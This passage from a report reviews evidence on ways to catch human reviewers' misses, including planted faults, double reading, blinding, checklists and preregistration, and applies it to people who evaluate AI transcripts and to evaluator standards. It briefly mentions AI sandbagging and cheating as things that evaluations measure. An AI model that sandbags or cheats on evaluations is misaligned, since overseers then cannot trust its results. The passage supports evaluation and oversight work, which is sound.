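Staff can also feel pressure before a launch. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pushed to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, because people can complete every required test and still feel that a bad result would be unwelcome.

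## Which remedies have been shown to work?

Random assignment and back-checks made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but an honest evaluator can still overlook a fault or misjudge it. Inspectors, doctors and scientists have tried several remedies for such errors. Some have done well in trials, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who evaluate AI.

### Planting known faults

Hiding known faults among ordinary items lets testers count how many an inspector catches. It also makes faults more common, which should reduce the tendency to miss faults because they are rare. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot the weapon learn at once that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they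 return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets improves detection. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In one session, 10% of 250 displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback. Another session included 50 extra displays with feedback. For about half the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the session, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms. Putting the extra displays in one block, with a T in half of them, worked about as well.

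When students looked for both T and O, planting helped more with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A reader who keeps finding planted examples of stolen passwords may therefore get better at spotting stolen passwords but not deception.

Planting faults can also make people more willing to report a fault without making them better at recognising one. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) showed people 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a weapon, and inserted ten bursts of 40 X-rays, half of which contained one. People missed fewer weapons but raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without, hardly changed. Later studies of airport screeners and cervical cancer screeners found that sensitivity did improve.

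Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 51 professional screeners 600 planted images from one airport, and the screeners judged that 34% looked wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images, but undercover investigators carried banned items through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so unrealistic images can't explain all of the gap. Still, a high score on planted images is weak evidence that a checkpoint is secure.

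AI researchers have planted faults mainly to test tools and methods, as METR did with its artificial examples of sandbagging and Anthropic did with its auditing game. OpenAI also used its inserted bugs to measure how many errors human reviewers caught. Nobody seems to have published a trial that mixed planted transcripts into reviewers' routine reading to see whether the reviewers then caught more real faults. Most of the work would be writing convincing transcripts. Someone would also have to keep a list of them so that no planted incident was counted as real in the results.

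### Having two people read everything

A second reader helps if the two readers miss different faults. In England, two people read each screening mammogram, and a further reading usually settles disagreements. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) examined a year of results for 805,206 women. Only the second reader had flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or about 9%. Settling disagreements also reduced the share of women called back for more tests to 4.1%, from the 4.8% that the first reader would have recalled.

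These figures may overstate the benefit, because a first reader who knows that a colleague will check the same image may take less care. The extra cancers also tended to be smaller and less aggressive. However, Taylor and Potts (2008) reached a similar conclusion from studies comparing double with single reading. When someone settled disagreements between the readers, double reading raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of a recall by 4% to 8%.

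Two readers may also miss the same things because both get tired towards the end of a batch. In a randomised trial of almost 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had some second readers go through the batch in reverse order. Pairs of readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. Tiredness at the end of a batch therefore probably caused few shared misses.

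Readers can also rely too much on each other or on a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had already checked the boards. Late in the task, the robot missed some defects. The people working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Those working with the robot spent as long looking, so the researchers suspect that they paid less attention to what they saw.

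Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared double reading with planting in the laboratory. In double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In planting, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Planting produced more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. With only 14 initial readers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

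Some AI evaluators already use second readers, as Weidinger and colleagues did for their conversations and METR did for Anthropic's risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's results or add independent methods. Independent methods cost more, but repeating the developer's test repeats any mistake in its design. No published study seems to measure how many extra faults a second reader finds in AI transcripts.

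### A review with 40 planted faults

Suppose a team reviews 2,000 transcripts, including 40 with planted faults. Two readers work separately and don't know which transcripts contain the planted faults. Each finds 60% of them, or 24. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of the faults (0.4 × 0.4), so together they will find 84%, or about 34.

If some faults are hard for everyone, the readers' misses will be correlated, and

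P(both miss) = 0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the readers always miss the same faults.

| Correlation (ρ) | Planted faults that both find | Planted faults that at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 34 (84%) |
| 0.25 | 17 | 31 (78%) |
| 0.5 | 19 | 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 24 | 24 (60%) |

Because the team knows where the planted faults are, it can count how many both readers found and estimate how correlated their detections are. The estimates will be rough. If a team finds 34 of the 40 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on such faults is about 71% to 93%.

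The pair may find a much smaller share of real faults than of planted ones. Whoever plants a fault has to think of it first, and will probably write something that another person would recognise. An inserted passage may also clash with the rest of the transcript, as the gun did with the purse. If each reader finds only 30% of real faults, the two together will find 51% at best. If they report ten real faults, a detection rate of 84% would imply that they missed about two more, while 51% would imply that they missed about ten.

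Forty planted faults would also do little to make faults seem common. They make up 2% of the transcripts, whereas about 16% of the X-rays in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment contained a weapon. Reaching 16% would take about 370 planted transcripts among the other 1,960. Planting 40 is more useful for measuring readers' performance than for improving it.

At ten minutes per transcript, each reader would need about 333 hours, including less than seven for the planted transcripts. A team with only one reader could still plant faults to estimate how much that reader misses.

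### Hiding what the reader doesn't need to know

Blinding means keeping information from people that could sway their judgement, such as which company made a model or what result a manager expects. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the patients' outcomes. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Misjudging a small share of patients was enough to cause this, so high agreement between graders doesn't rule out bias.

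But in a much larger study, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in results. Those trials may have differed in many other ways, so comparing two assessors within the same trial is a better test of how blinding affects a grader. The 21 trials that allowed this comparison may not be typical, though.

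Forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking for cases where a reader eventually needs the information. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and record their interpretation before they see the suspect's profile. In later versions, analysts can revise their first judgement but must record the change.

Dror and Hampikian (2011) showed why the order might matter. They gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accused another, and had concluded that the accused man could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. The study doesn't show who was right, and it didn't test sequential unmasking.

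A transcript reader could work in the same way, recording a verdict before seeing the model's name or the monitor's flag. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues supports this, because wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. The method mostly requires software and time for people to reconsider their verdicts. If people read only flagged transcripts, they already know what the monitor decided, so the method doesn't suit those reviews unless the team mixes in some unflagged transcripts.

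Chatbot Arena hides models' names from its voters, but they may still recognise a model by its style. A team can check for this by asking readers to guess which model wrote each response. If readers choosing between two models guess correctly 80% of the time, the blinding has largely failed.

### Checklists

A checklist reminds people of things they know but might forget. In an experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), 48 computer science students looked for faults in software requirements. Students with a checklist did no better than students who searched however they liked. Students given a specific procedure for finding one class of fault found more faults overall. The checklist's questions may have been too general to change how anyone searched.

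Evidence from surgery also suggests that a checklist's results depend on how people use it. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that adopted surgical checklists and found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals, and the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered for a closely supported project.

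Checklists for reports have had disappointing results too. *PLOS ONE* randomly chose some researchers submitting animal studies and asked them for a completed reporting checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) found that none of the 762 accepted papers complied fully with the reporting guidelines, whether or not a checklist had been requested. A checklist is easy to fill in, but someone has to check the answers against the paper.

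In AI, Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find flaws in ten benchmarks and repair one of them. This shows that experts using the checklist can find real faults, but the study had no comparison group working without one. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 25 earlier works to propose a checklist for evaluation reports. It covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access they had, and who reviewed the work. A reader could then see, for example, that the evaluators had only API access, but the checklist wouldn't help evaluators find faults during the test.

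### Deciding before the results arrive

Preregistration can fix what will count as success and how to analyse the data, and it may have changed results in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers began to register such trials publicly in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Ordinary treatment also improved over the period, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to show, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

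Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found a similar difference in psychology when they compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the authors have results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, but this seems unlikely to account for such a large gap.

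A published plan does little if nobody compares it with the final report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned or explained every change.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice, meaning that a team should write, review and approve its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts work with the model. It also recommends that evaluators improve their prompts on one set of questions and keep a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score. This prevents them from tuning a prompt to the questions that produce the published result.

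Nobody seems to have compared preregistered AI evaluations with ordinary ones, but a plan would clearly have helped in some cases. METR could have decided how to count cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could have set a threshold for yes answers before it surveyed its staff.

Writing and reviewing an analysis plan takes a few days, a large part of a ten-business-day access period. The plan can also be wrong. For example, graders may learn from the outputs that their criteria were too strict. Evaluators can then publish both the planned and revised analyses and explain the change.

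A threshold chosen in advance also helps less when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, as METR found with Anthropic's early warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. This would work much like preregistration if the developer had to state each claim, and what would disprove it, before the evaluators began.

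### What standards ask of AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes requirements on access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and redactions. None of the requirements it describes involves planted faults, a second reader, blinding or preregistration, so an evaluator could apparently meet them all and still not know how many faults its readers miss.

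AEF-1 does include a checklist, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its questions are too narrow. One asks whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered no for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist wouldn't have known about them. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

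Bak-Coleman also notes that an economist who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist does not mention his former job. These examples show gaps in the questions, but not that anyone changed a finding. Adding questions about recent jobs and pending offers would be an easy improvement.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, is the closest the forum comes to asking for double inspection. It asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with company staff. However, the organisations would cover different risks, so two of them might never examine the same evidence.

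The letter names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, so their adoption doesn't show that it appeals to other evaluators. The public evidence of compliance is mainly evaluators' own checklists and statements, and there seems to be nothing like Gujarat's back-checks.

The international network's guidance is also voluntary, and it doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which all rely heavily on human judgement. The EU's code of practice goes further in one respect by requiring evaluations to be valid and reproducible. That gives developers who sign it a reason to use some of these remedies, but a flawed test that gives the same answer every time can meet the reproducibility requirement more easily than a careful reading by two people who sometimes disagree.

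Outsiders can check some of an evaluator's promises more easily than others. SecureBio promises to disclose who funded each assessment and whether redactions materially affected its conclusions, and anyone can look for these statements in its reports. It also promises not to give developers the answers to its private tests, but an outsider could verify that only with access to its records.
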